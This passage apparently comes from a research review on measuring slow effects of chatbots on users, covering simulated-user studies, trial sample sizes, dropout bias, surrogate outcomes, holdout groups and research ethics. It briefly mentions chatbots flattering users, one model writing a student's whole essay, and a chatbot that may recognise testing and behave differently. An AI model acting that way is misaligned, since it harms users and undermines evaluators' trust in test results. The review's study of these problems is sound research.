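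Now suppose that the chatbot never changes. Its daily scores vary at random around a fixed level, they are as likely to be above it as below it, and no two averages are ever exactly equal. From day 2 onwards, the running mean is above the first score whenever the average of the later days is above it. With no drift, this is as likely as the reverse, so R drops from 100% on day 1 to about 50% on day 2 and stays there. The area is the average of 29 daily intervals, the first with a height of 75 and the rest with a height of 50:

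(75 + 28 × 50)/29 = 50.9.

The table compares these values with the reported ones.

| Model | Share passing on day 30 (%) | Area |
|---|---|---|
| No drift, symmetric scores without ties | 50 | 50.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.1 | 54.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 55.6 | 60.7 |

Across all six models, 203 of the 432 trials (47.0%) passed on day 30. If the true share were 50% and the trials were independent, the result would fall between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time. MiniMax's 37.5% looks more like real decline, but each model had only 72 trials. Under the same assumptions, at least one of six unchanging models would land that far from 50% about 24% of the time.

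Real scores sometimes tie because the judge gives whole numbers from 0 to 4, and a tie counts as a pass. Suppose a chatbot gets a 2, a 3 or a 4 with equal probability every day. The second score ties with the first a third of the time, so 67% of trials pass on day 2. Ties become rarer as the average covers more days, so the share of trials that pass falls gradually towards 50%. This would look like slow deterioration, even though the chatbot has not changed.

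Lopsided scores can produce an even more misleading curve. Suppose a very safe chatbot scores 4 on 90% of days and 3 on the rest. If a trial starts with a 4, a single 3 permanently lowers the running mean below the first score. The share of trials that pass on day t is 0.1 + 0.9ᵗ, which is 58% after a week, 22% after 20 days and 14% after 30. The area under the curve is about 38.

These numbers are close to some of the lowest in the study. For reinforcing rules and norms with young children, the area was 35.9 and only 17% of trials passed on day 30. Shen and colleagues treat this as a sign of delayed risk, but they also list it among the dimensions that models handle relatively well. A chatbot that starts near the top of the scale has little room to rise, so almost any change in its score will be a drop.

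The age groups fit this explanation too.

| Age group | Average safety score | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 19–29 | 2.64 | 56.1 |
| 3–6 | 2.91 | 55.3 |
| 7–13 | 3.17 | 54.5 |
| 14–18 | 3.17 | 51.3 |

Groups with higher average scores tend to have lower areas. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests are most misleading for adolescents, but the measure could produce this order even if nothing changed over the month. The measure can't explain every difference, since DeepSeek-V3 had both the lowest average safety of the six models and the second-lowest area.

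The figure of 20 days has a similar problem. Shen and colleagues chose it partly because R fell by only another 1.39 percentage points between day 20 and day 30. But a running mean tends to level off anyway, because each new day has less weight than the one before. The decline left before day 30 must also shrink to zero by day 30, even if the risk would have kept growing afterward. The figure of 140 turns is 20 days multiplied by the maximum of seven turns a day.

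The chatbots may still have drifted. The average score on each day would be much more informative, because it stays flat when nothing changes, regardless of ties or the shape of the distribution. The main text reports averages over all 30 days and the curves for R, but no daily averages. Shen and colleagues could also shuffle each trial's 30 scores many times and recalculate the curve each time. If the real curve looked like the shuffled ones, there would be no evidence of drift. Both tests should use the judge's original scores, because its later corrections lower only the scores from earlier days and could hide a decline.

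Even a clear decline in the daily averages could have two causes. The chatbot might behave worse because of its history with Ella, or Ella's messages might become harder to answer well as her state worsens. To separate these causes, testers could send Ella's messages from day 30 to a copy of the chatbot with no memory of her.

### Other ways to drive a simulated user

TSJ adjusts Ella's numbers one at a time. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated patients around networks in which symptoms, thoughts and events affect one another. For example, anxiety may stop someone from talking about their problems, which leaves them more isolated and therefore more anxious.

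The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One model, the observer, builds a network from a description of the patient, and another, the actor, writes the patient's messages. Some links start out hidden, because patients do not always recognise or mention what drives them, and the conversation can bring these links out. During training, the observer reads the finished conversation and tries to reconstruct the network. The actor scores higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

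Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed patients from four simulators for 15 minutes each. They gave SimAI's patients the highest rating for authenticity (4.60 out of 5), but rated them lower for staying in role (3.87, compared with 4.47 for the top-rated simulator). In a safety test with 42 simulated users in long conversations, GPT-4o had the highest risk score and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between.

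A simulated patient who sounds authentic for 15 minutes may not change realistically over months. The training rewards conversations that match the network, but it doesn't test whether the network matches what happens in people. The network's links also stay the same throughout a conversation, so SimAI is better suited to testing how a chatbot responds when an existing problem surfaces than to showing how it might create a new one. Li and colleagues say the simulator still needs checking against long-term data from people.

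*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) steers the simulated user towards particular moments instead of letting a story develop. The team collected 809 criteria for good and bad chatbot behaviour from experts and existing tests. A language model then wrote the scenarios, and experts reviewed a sample. Conversations last up to six turns, and in some turns the user has a set objective, called an anchor. For example, someone choosing between a design course and a programming course asks the chatbot to decide for them, and at turn three they stress that enrolment is about to close.

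The simulator words each message to fit the chatbot's last reply, so every chatbot faces the same pressure without a fixed script. The researchers repeated conversations and compared the runs in pairs. Only one run in the pair covered a given planned objective 18.9% of the time without anchors and 6.1% of the time with them.

Across 48,540 conversations, ten chatbot models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for helpful behaviour, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. For learning and skills, they avoided harm in just 16.3%. In one case, a student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis statement and an outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually supplied the whole essay. These rates come from stress tests, so they don't show how often chatbots behave this way in ordinary use.

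A chatbot that writes students' essays could plausibly weaken their skills over a year, but a six-turn conversation cannot show that happening. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that ImpactBench cannot represent dependency, changes in belief or loss of skills. It tests for possible causes of slow effects, whereas TSJ also simulates the effects. This makes ImpactBench's results easier to trust, because they do not depend on a simulated person changing as a real one would.

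A comparison group can make a simulation more informative. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues put each of nine personas through three versions of a 12-turn conversation. The chatbot received periodic grounding prompts, a single safety instruction, or neither. Its support for unfounded beliefs, scored from −1 to 4, was 0.55 points lower with periodic prompts than with neither. Because all three groups used the same personas, the prompts probably caused the difference, at least for these nine.

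Comparisons are riskier when testers change the simulated user's instructions. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) asks whether differences between simulated conditions can be interpreted causally, since simulated experiments can be confounded. If the instructions mention that Ella has talked to a chatbot every night for a year, the model may portray a lonelier girl than if they mention that she has never used one. The two Ellas then differ in more than their chatbot use, just as real heavy and light users do.

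### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones, in which seven simulators attempted the same tasks with a chatbot. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a detailed persona. Simulated users also tended to reveal more about themselves, express more joy and praise the chatbot much more. A model trained on real users' messages was closer to real behaviour overall, but it still missed some patterns, such as how people mention past clients and colleagues when working on a job application.

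*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

Simulated users are easier to help than real ones, which can make a chatbot look better than it is. But they could lead a study to either overestimate or underestimate slow effects. A simulated user who confides everything on the first day might become attached too quickly, while one who is always cheerful might never become lonely. A chatbot could also recognise from their style that it is being tested, and may then behave differently.

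The feedback loop behind shared delusions depends on how a user reacts when a chatbot agrees or disagrees. Huang (2026) studied this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, using real conversations where a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each.

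The simulator reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a claim that a model judge considered false, the simulator objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing falls into a black hole, and the chatbot partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, which was supposed to be playing that user, explained what was wrong with it. A simulator that corrects the false beliefs it is supposed to hold could make a sycophantic chatbot look harmless.

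Simulators running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back too often after both. Huang concludes that researchers should check this for each simulator. These results rely on model judges rather than new human labels.

A simulated user can also drift from its assigned persona. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who talks to a friend about school. They generated 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, and model judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without any correction, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. If the friend had been a chatbot under test, it could have been wrongly credited with reducing the student's symptoms.

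Repeating the full persona during the conversation slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%. The best method used a second model to identify which symptoms had faded and write specific instructions to bring them back. It slowed the decline by 87%, but the average still fell from 26.6 to 18.9. Some of the drop may be because the judges saw only the latest few messages, and symptoms may be less visible when the student changes the subject. TSJ gives its actor new private thoughts every day, which may help, but Leins and colleagues found substantial drift within a single conversation.

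Simulated users sometimes gradually copy the language and opinions of the chatbot they are talking to, which Luo and Laban (2026) describe in *SPASM* as "echoing". A researcher could mistake this for evidence that chatbots make people think alike. Part of the cause may be that the two models share one conversation history and can lose track of who said what. When Luo and Laban relabelled the history so that each model saw its own messages as "self" and the other's as "partner", human checkers found no echoing. Their results also suggest that the simulated user's messages depend more on which model plays the chatbot than on which model plays the user. Two chatbots may therefore seem to affect people differently when they only affect the simulator differently.

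Personas can also become stereotypes. Liu and colleagues warn that simulations may turn marginalised groups into caricatures, and the same could happen with vulnerable people. A model told to play a lonely teenager may write about loneliness in every message, while a real lonely teenager might mostly ask about homework. Since some harms require a rare combination of person and situation, a simulator that produces only typical cases could miss them.

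Simulators also have little basis for simulating a reaction that nobody has described, because language models learn how people react from text. If ten years with an AI companion had some new effect, today's models would have no examples of it. TSJ is limited further because it tracks only the variables its designers chose. In the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, people became less satisfied with their social interactions, but a simulator could show this only if it included the user's friends and tracked how satisfying the user found those interactions. Simulation can still combine known reactions in unexpected ways. But models are also trained on many articles about dependence on AI, so a simulated user who becomes dependent may reflect those articles rather than how real people behave.

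### Checking a simulator against a human trial

Forecasters earn trust by making predictions before they know the outcome, and researchers could hold simulators to the same standard.

1. Choose a finished human trial of several weeks whose results the simulator's models cannot have read, because they are unpublished or appeared after the models' training data ends.
2. Create a simulated counterpart for each participant from the questionnaire they completed at the start. Give the counterparts the same assistants, schedule and questions as the real participants, and include the comparison group.
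3. Fix the simulator's settings and record its predictions before the team sees the human results.
4. Compare the direction, size and timing of each effect, including outcomes that did not change.
5. Repeat this with other trials, and extrapolate to longer periods only if the simulator keeps passing.

The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. Random guessing would get the directions of five independent effects all right about 3% of the time, and more often if the outcomes are related, as they often are. In the trial of sycophantic advice, satisfaction fell by about d = 0.2, and there was no detectable effect on time spent with others. A simulator that predicted a large drop in both would be badly wrong despite getting the direction of the first effect right. The trial's estimate for satisfaction also has a margin of error of about 0.15, so it is compatible with predicted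 drops of both 0.1 and 0.3, and only a very large trial could distinguish a good simulator from a mediocre one. Simulating more users makes the prediction more precise without making the simulator more realistic.

For slow effects, the most revealing test of a simulator may be whether its users change when real people do. In the four-week British trial, people lost much of their initial preference for a warm, relationship-seeking model. A simulator whose users are always enthusiastic would probably miss this decline.

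In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to this procedure for a single session. They had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four models and rate them, which took about 52 minutes on average. GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment, using a profile the person had provided two years earlier. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the models but was far worse at predicting individual judgements than people are at repeating their own. The simulated participants also discussed different topics, resembled one another much more than the real ones did, and were more influenced by a model's position on the screen.

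A simulator like this could help a company choose which of two models to test on people first, but it gives little basis for predicting which users will be harmed. No one appears to have published a check of such a simulator against a human trial of effects that take weeks to develop. The existing long trials could serve as tests, as long as the simulator runs on models trained before the results came out.

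Even a simulator that passed would need a further test before anyone relied on it for a whole year. Researchers could fit it to the first two weeks of a four-week trial and have it predict the last two. But two simulators could match all four weeks and still differ about later months. In one, users might tire of flattery after two months, while in the other they might start to see their friends less. Only surveying the trial participants again later would show which was right.

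## What long studies cost and how the wait can be shortened

Researchers can simulate a year of chatbot use in hours, but they still have to check the result in a study of real people. The cost of that study depends mostly on how many people it needs, and detecting small or rare effects takes the most people.

### How many people a study needs

In the three-week trial of sycophantic advice, flattery lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives by about d = 0.2. To compare two groups and have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, researchers need this many people in each group:

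n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. With d = 0.2, n is about 390. If 30% of participants are expected to leave before the end, the study has to recruit 390/0.7, or about 560 per group. A year-long study can lose many more. Only 46% of the people in Folk and Dunn's panel answered all four surveys, and a trial with similar losses would need about 850 recruits per group.

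For a harm that either happens to someone or doesn't, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. Detecting a rise from 1.0 to 1.5 cases per thousand takes about 78,000 people per group. Even then the researchers would expect only 78 cases in one group and 117 in the other. ChatGPT's provider could run such a study on less than 0.02% of its weekly users, but few universities could.

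Studies need fewer people if researchers measure loneliness at the start and adjust for it. The required n is then multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and last scores. With r = 0.7, about 200 people per group are enough instead of 390. For rare harms, researchers can recruit people at high risk. If their rates are ten times higher, 7,700 people per group are enough, but this means deliberately recruiting the people the product could hurt most.

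Paying participants can make long studies expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI assistants. At that rate, a four-week trial with 560 people per group would cost up to $180,000 in payments, and a year-long trial up to $2.3 million. Payments could be much lower in many studies, because answering a few surveys is less of a sacrifice than giving up ChatGPT.

Staff are the other large expense. Long and colleagues list fixing bugs, recruiting people and keeping them in the study among the burdens of testing an AI tool over a long period. The French trial of personal conversations avoided some of this work by letting people use any AI tool they liked and report how often they used it. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't tell which kinds of reply caused the harm.

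### When more people leave one group than the other

Losing participants at random only makes a study less precise, but the result becomes biased if different kinds of people leave each group. Imagine two groups of 400, each with 100 lonely people who score 70 on a loneliness scale and 300 others who score 40. One group gets a chatbot, which has no effect on anyone. In the other group, half of the lonely people lose interest and leave. The average score among those who remain is then 47.5 in the chatbot group and 44.3 in the other, so the chatbot seems to make people lonelier.

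Researchers can calculate how much the results could be skewed when more people drop out of one group than the other. Fréget and colleagues planned to use a method called Lee bounds, which removes people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same share. Nobody knows which people to remove, so the method runs the calculation twice, first removing those with the highest scores and then those with the lowest.

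In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks stayed to the end, compared with 74% of those who gave it up for a day. The method would remove (86 − 74)/86, or 14%, of the remaining two-week group, once by dropping the loneliest people and once by dropping the least lonely. If loneliness follows a bell curve, each removal shifts the group's average by about 0.26 standard deviations. If the measured effect were a reduction in loneliness of 0.2, the true effect could then be anything from a reduction of 0.46 to an increase of 0.06, even before allowing for chance. If the two groups had kept 86% and 84%, the range would be only a reduction of 0.14 to 0.26.

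The bounds also assume that being assigned to one group rather than the other can make people leave the study but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left. This assumption may be wrong if a chatbot bores some people and captivates others.

It may be better to spend money on keeping people in a study than on recruiting more of them, because a larger sample does not narrow the part of the range that comes from unequal dropout. Fréget and colleagues first ran a pilot with 1,000 people and found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

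### Results that arrive after the model has gone

Publication can take longer than the study. Microsoft's researchers tracked Copilot users until September 2024, and their results appeared in May 2026. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) appeared the same month and used surveys of US adults that ended in January 2025. It found no link between frequent use of generative AI and later depressive symptoms, but could not rule out harm to vulnerable people.

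The French trial was much faster. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), the trial's registration, lists ethical approval on 9 October 2025 and the start of the conversations on 26 January 2026. The working paper was out by 6 August. The 28 days of conversation took up less than a tenth of those ten months, so a team could save a lot of time without shortening the exposure, for example by getting approval in advance for a series of similar trials.

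If the harm is real, more people are harmed while a long study runs. For example, if a product used by 100 million people raises the yearly rate of some harm from 1.0 to 1.5 per thousand, each year of waiting means 50,000 more cases.

The model may also be retired before a long study ends. The trial of sycophantic advice used GPT-4o, which OpenAI (2026) removed from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, about four months after its release. Models last longer in the API, the interface that developers and many researchers use. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 23 October 2026 for the original GPT-4o and 11 December for the first version of GPT-5.

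OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring most models but only three for chat variants, so a year-long trial could lose its model partway through. The company says some customers may be able to pay for continued access. The four-week British trial used Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, so anyone with a copy can repeat the experiment in ten years.

Findings about how people respond to a certain behaviour should last longer than findings about a product, and can stay useful after the model studied is withdrawn. The British trial varied how strongly the model sought a relationship, so researchers can measure that behaviour in a new model and look up the effect the trial found at that level. This assumes that a much more capable model affects people in the same way when it seeks a relationship equally strongly, which a short trial with the new model could partly check. The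 French result is harder to apply to new models, because participants used whatever tools they liked in early 2026 and nobody recorded how those tools behaved. Failure rates from a replay test go out of date fastest, but they are also the cheapest to update.

### Predicting the late result from early ones

A surrogate outcome is something researchers can measure quickly and use to predict an outcome that takes long to appear. Cancer researchers, for example, may use the size of a tumour to predict survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. Researchers need a short experiment that measures the surrogates, and older records that contain both the surrogates and the long-term outcome. In the simplest case, the predicted long-term effect is

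τ = γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + …

Here τ₁ is the effect of the new product on the first surrogate, and γ₁ is how strongly that surrogate predicts the long-term outcome in the older records when the other surrogates stay the same.

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that had already been followed for nine years. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years but by 11.7 points in the first six quarters, so projecting the early effect forward would have greatly overstated the benefit. The researchers used records from three other parts of California to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predict later employment, then applied this to Riverside's first six quarters. The resulting index predicted an average effect of 6.1 points over the nine years, but only 1.1 points when it used one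 quarter of data.

Eighteen months of data could therefore have replaced nine years of data. However, the researchers know that eighteen months were enough, and three were not, only because someone had collected data for the full nine years.

The method requires a fair comparison in the short experiment, which randomisation provides, and it depends on two assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the product affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. The second, comparability, is that the surrogates predict that outcome equally well in the old records and the new experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that comparability assumes a common relationship across data that may vary greatly. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions cannot be tested with the two datasets alone.

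They illustrate the danger with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy something. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks but no more purchases, and an index based on clicks would still predict more purchases.

User approval could mislead a chatbot company in the same way. Let the long-term outcome be loneliness after a year, and let the surrogates be approval of the chatbot and time spent with other people, all in standard deviations. In the company's old records, people who approved more were slightly less lonely a year later (γ₁ = −0.1), perhaps because the chatbot had given them good advice. People who spent more time with others were much less lonely (γ₂ = −0.4). A new, more flattering version raises approval by 0.5 and reduces time with others by 0.1. The index predicts

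(−0.1 × 0.5) + (−0.4 × −0.1) = −0.05 + 0.04 = −0.01,

a tiny fall in loneliness. But if approval won by flattery does nothing for loneliness, the first term should be zero and the true effect is a rise of 0.04. Adding the second surrogate brought the prediction closer to the truth, but the sign is still wrong.

These numbers are invented, but approval and well-being did diverge in the French trial, where people found the conversations pleasant but became lonelier. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family, which suggests that time with others is a better surrogate for well-being than enjoyment is. After releasing a sycophantic version of GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, OpenAI committed to blocking releases if proxy measurements or testers' impressions indicate a problem, even when A/B tests look good.

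### What online platforms have learned

Social networks and streaming services have faced this problem for years. In *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues collected the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that short and long experiments rarely give opposite results. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also used 200 Netflix experiments, concludes that testing more ideas quickly is worth the loss in reliability.

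This offers only limited reassurance about safety. The platforms mostly wanted to know whether people would keep using the product, and someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot will keep using it. A wrong decision at Netflix mainly costs the company money, whereas a wrong decision about a chatbot's safety would harm its users. The experts also said that reversals do happen in some areas, including content quality. Flattery may be similar, since it is attractive at first and does its harm later.

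The size of an effect can also change a lot over time. On social media, according to the experts, the effect of a new ranking method on daily use takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it approaches that size exponentially, a two-week experiment measures only 29% of the final effect. It therefore needs about 12 times as many people to detect the effect as an experiment that measures it at full size.

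Surrogates also go out of date. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that notices that people who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and so might send everyone a notification every seventh day. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict much about activity on day 60. They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, because it takes one to show that a surrogate works.

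### Keeping some users on the old version

A company can run a long experiment without delaying a release by giving the new version to almost everyone and keeping a randomly chosen holdout group on the old one. The holdout can be fairly small because the other group is so large that its rate is known almost exactly. If the old version causes 1.0 cases per thousand people and the new one 1.5, a holdout of about 31,000 people is enough to detect the difference, compared with 78,000 in each group of a trial with equal groups.

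Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer rules against low-quality content such as clickbait. According to Sigerson and colleagues, after a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. A one-month test would have supported dropping the rules, but after two years these users were less active than everyone else.

A holdout works only if the two versions stay different and each person stays with one of them. Companies keep updating their products, so after a year the study may be comparing the old version with a series of twenty new ones. It can then show that something in the series did harm, but not which update was responsible. Someone in the holdout might also switch to a competitor's chatbot. And the company has to keep an old model with known faults running, which takes computing power and engineers' time.

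Staggered release is cheaper. The company gives the new version to a random half of its users in January and the rest in March, and compares the halves in between. This takes little beyond waiting, but it can detect only effects that appear within two months. The company could keep comparing the halves after March, but they would differ only in that one had used the new version for two months longer. If a harmful effect levels off, both halves end up equally harmed and the comparison shows no difference.

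Who goes first should be chosen at random. If a company starts with its most enthusiastic users, or with one country, the groups may differ for reasons other than the AI.

### Standing panels and early stopping

Researchers outside the companies could save time with a standing panel. They would recruit several thousand people once, survey them every few months, and offer randomly chosen members each new model as it appears. Recruitment, first measurements and much of the ethical review would be complete by the day a model is released. The models could also share a comparison group, so one trial of three models would need 1,560 people (four groups of 390) instead of the 2,340 needed for three separate trials with two groups each.

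A panel used to test one model after another changes over time. If 10% of members leave between surveys, only 43% of the original members remain after eight intervals, and they may be unusually conscientious. Filling out the same loneliness questionnaire repeatedly may also change how people answer it. Someone who spent the spring with a flattering model may carry its effects into a trial of the next one. Randomising again for each model keeps the comparison fair, but the results then apply to experienced users. Researchers also have to compare each model's users with a comparison group surveyed at the same time, because loneliness may change from winter to summer.

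Stopping rules let researchers end a trial as soon as the answer is clear, but checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If a chatbot has no effect and researchers test for one at five evenly spaced points, each at the usual 5% level, they have a 14% chance of wrongly finding an effect at least once. Requiring a significance level of about 1.6% at each check brings that chance back to 5%.

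A trial that stops early tends to exaggerate the effect, because it is more likely to stop when chance has made the effect look large. It also misses effects that would have appeared later. If Facebook had planned to stop as soon as one feed produced more activity, it might have stopped after a month and drawn the wrong conclusion. For slow effects, it makes sense to stop early for harm but not for apparent benefit.

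### Who gets the worse version

Every trial of a harmful product gives someone the worse version. Medical researchers usually justify this by equipoise, meaning that experts are uncertain which option is better. That uncertainty can disappear during the trial, so researchers need to decide beforehand how much evidence of harm will make them stop.

If a new version reduces a serious harm from 1.5 to 1.0 cases per thousand people per year, detecting the reduction would take a holdout of about 47,000 people kept on the old version. About 24 of them would suffer a harm that the new version would have prevented. For a product with 100 million users, the result could help prevent 50,000 cases a year. But those 24 people gain nothing, and if the harm is a suicide attempt, it is hard to see how a company could justify the holdout to their families.

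If short tests already show that the new version handles suicidal users better, there is no longer equipoise for that part of the product, and a lack of long-term evidence would not justify withholding it from some users. The company can give everyone the improved crisis replies and limit the holdout to changes whose value is uncertain, such as a warmer tone.

Researchers can also exclude people at high risk. This protects them during the trial but yields little evidence about the group that most needs it. Researchers could instead include them and monitor them more closely, or study reduced exposure, as in the trial that paid people to give up AI. Even reducing exposure could harm someone who relies on a chatbot for company.

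Consent is harder in a long study because people may change during it. Someone who agrees in January to talk to a warm chatbot may not foresee being attached to it by June. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which researchers keep asking participants whether they still agree instead of relying on one form at the start. This helps only if attached participants can still judge whether to leave, so someone else should also watch for harm.

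### Whether to act before the evidence is in

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) opens with Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 at age 14. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, while scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies cause harm. Orben and Matias describe a cycle, summarised by the University of Cambridge, in which companies leave safety research to independent scientists who lack money and data. Good evidence then arrives too late for governments to act, which gives companies little reason to pay for more of it. Matias adds that products change so fast that research can be out of date before it is finished.

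They propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold at which researchers and policymakers could start testing remedies while still studying the harm. Panels of experts or affected people could set the threshold, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research. They also want public registries where people can report harms, like those for car crashes. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* supports this, arguing that people who are being harmed cannot wait for science to catch up, and that they lose trust in scientists who tell them to wait.

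Past cases give some support for acting early. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that tobacco and asbestos companies hid and confused research on their products for decades. If regulators always wait for proof, a company can gain years of sales by making proof harder to get.

One reason to wait is that early evidence is often wrong. Fang and colleagues' first abstract reported effects of voice and personal conversation that the revised one no longer mentions. A registry would collect reports of harm without showing how many people used the product unharmed, and a single news story could multiply those reports. A hasty rule could also take a useful chatbot away from people who have nobody else to talk to. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, think the best way to prepare for research on AI and young people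 is to correct the recurring weaknesses of earlier research on the internet and mental health.

Better trials may not settle such disputes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky, Orben and colleagues, 2025) notes that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomised trials tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. It questions the habit of trusting the trials and concluding that the worries are overstated. A trial that changes one person's feed for a few weeks can easily miss what happens when all of that person's friends use the same product for years.

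Actions with smaller downsides need less evidence to justify them. If p is the probability that the harm is real, H is the harm that acting now would prevent during the wait, and C is the downside of acting, then acting is worthwhile when pH is greater than C. If there is a 20% chance that a product causes 50,000 extra cases a year, waiting a year leads to 10,000 extra cases on average. That would justify changes a company can reverse in a day, such as adding a reminder to take a break or making the AI less flattering by default. It might not justify a ban, which could have much larger downsides and would be difficult to undo.

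Acting early can also produce evidence. If a company makes its AI less flattering by default for a random half of its users in January and for the rest in June, the first half gets the protection five months sooner than if everyone had waited, and researchers can compare the two groups to see whether it works.
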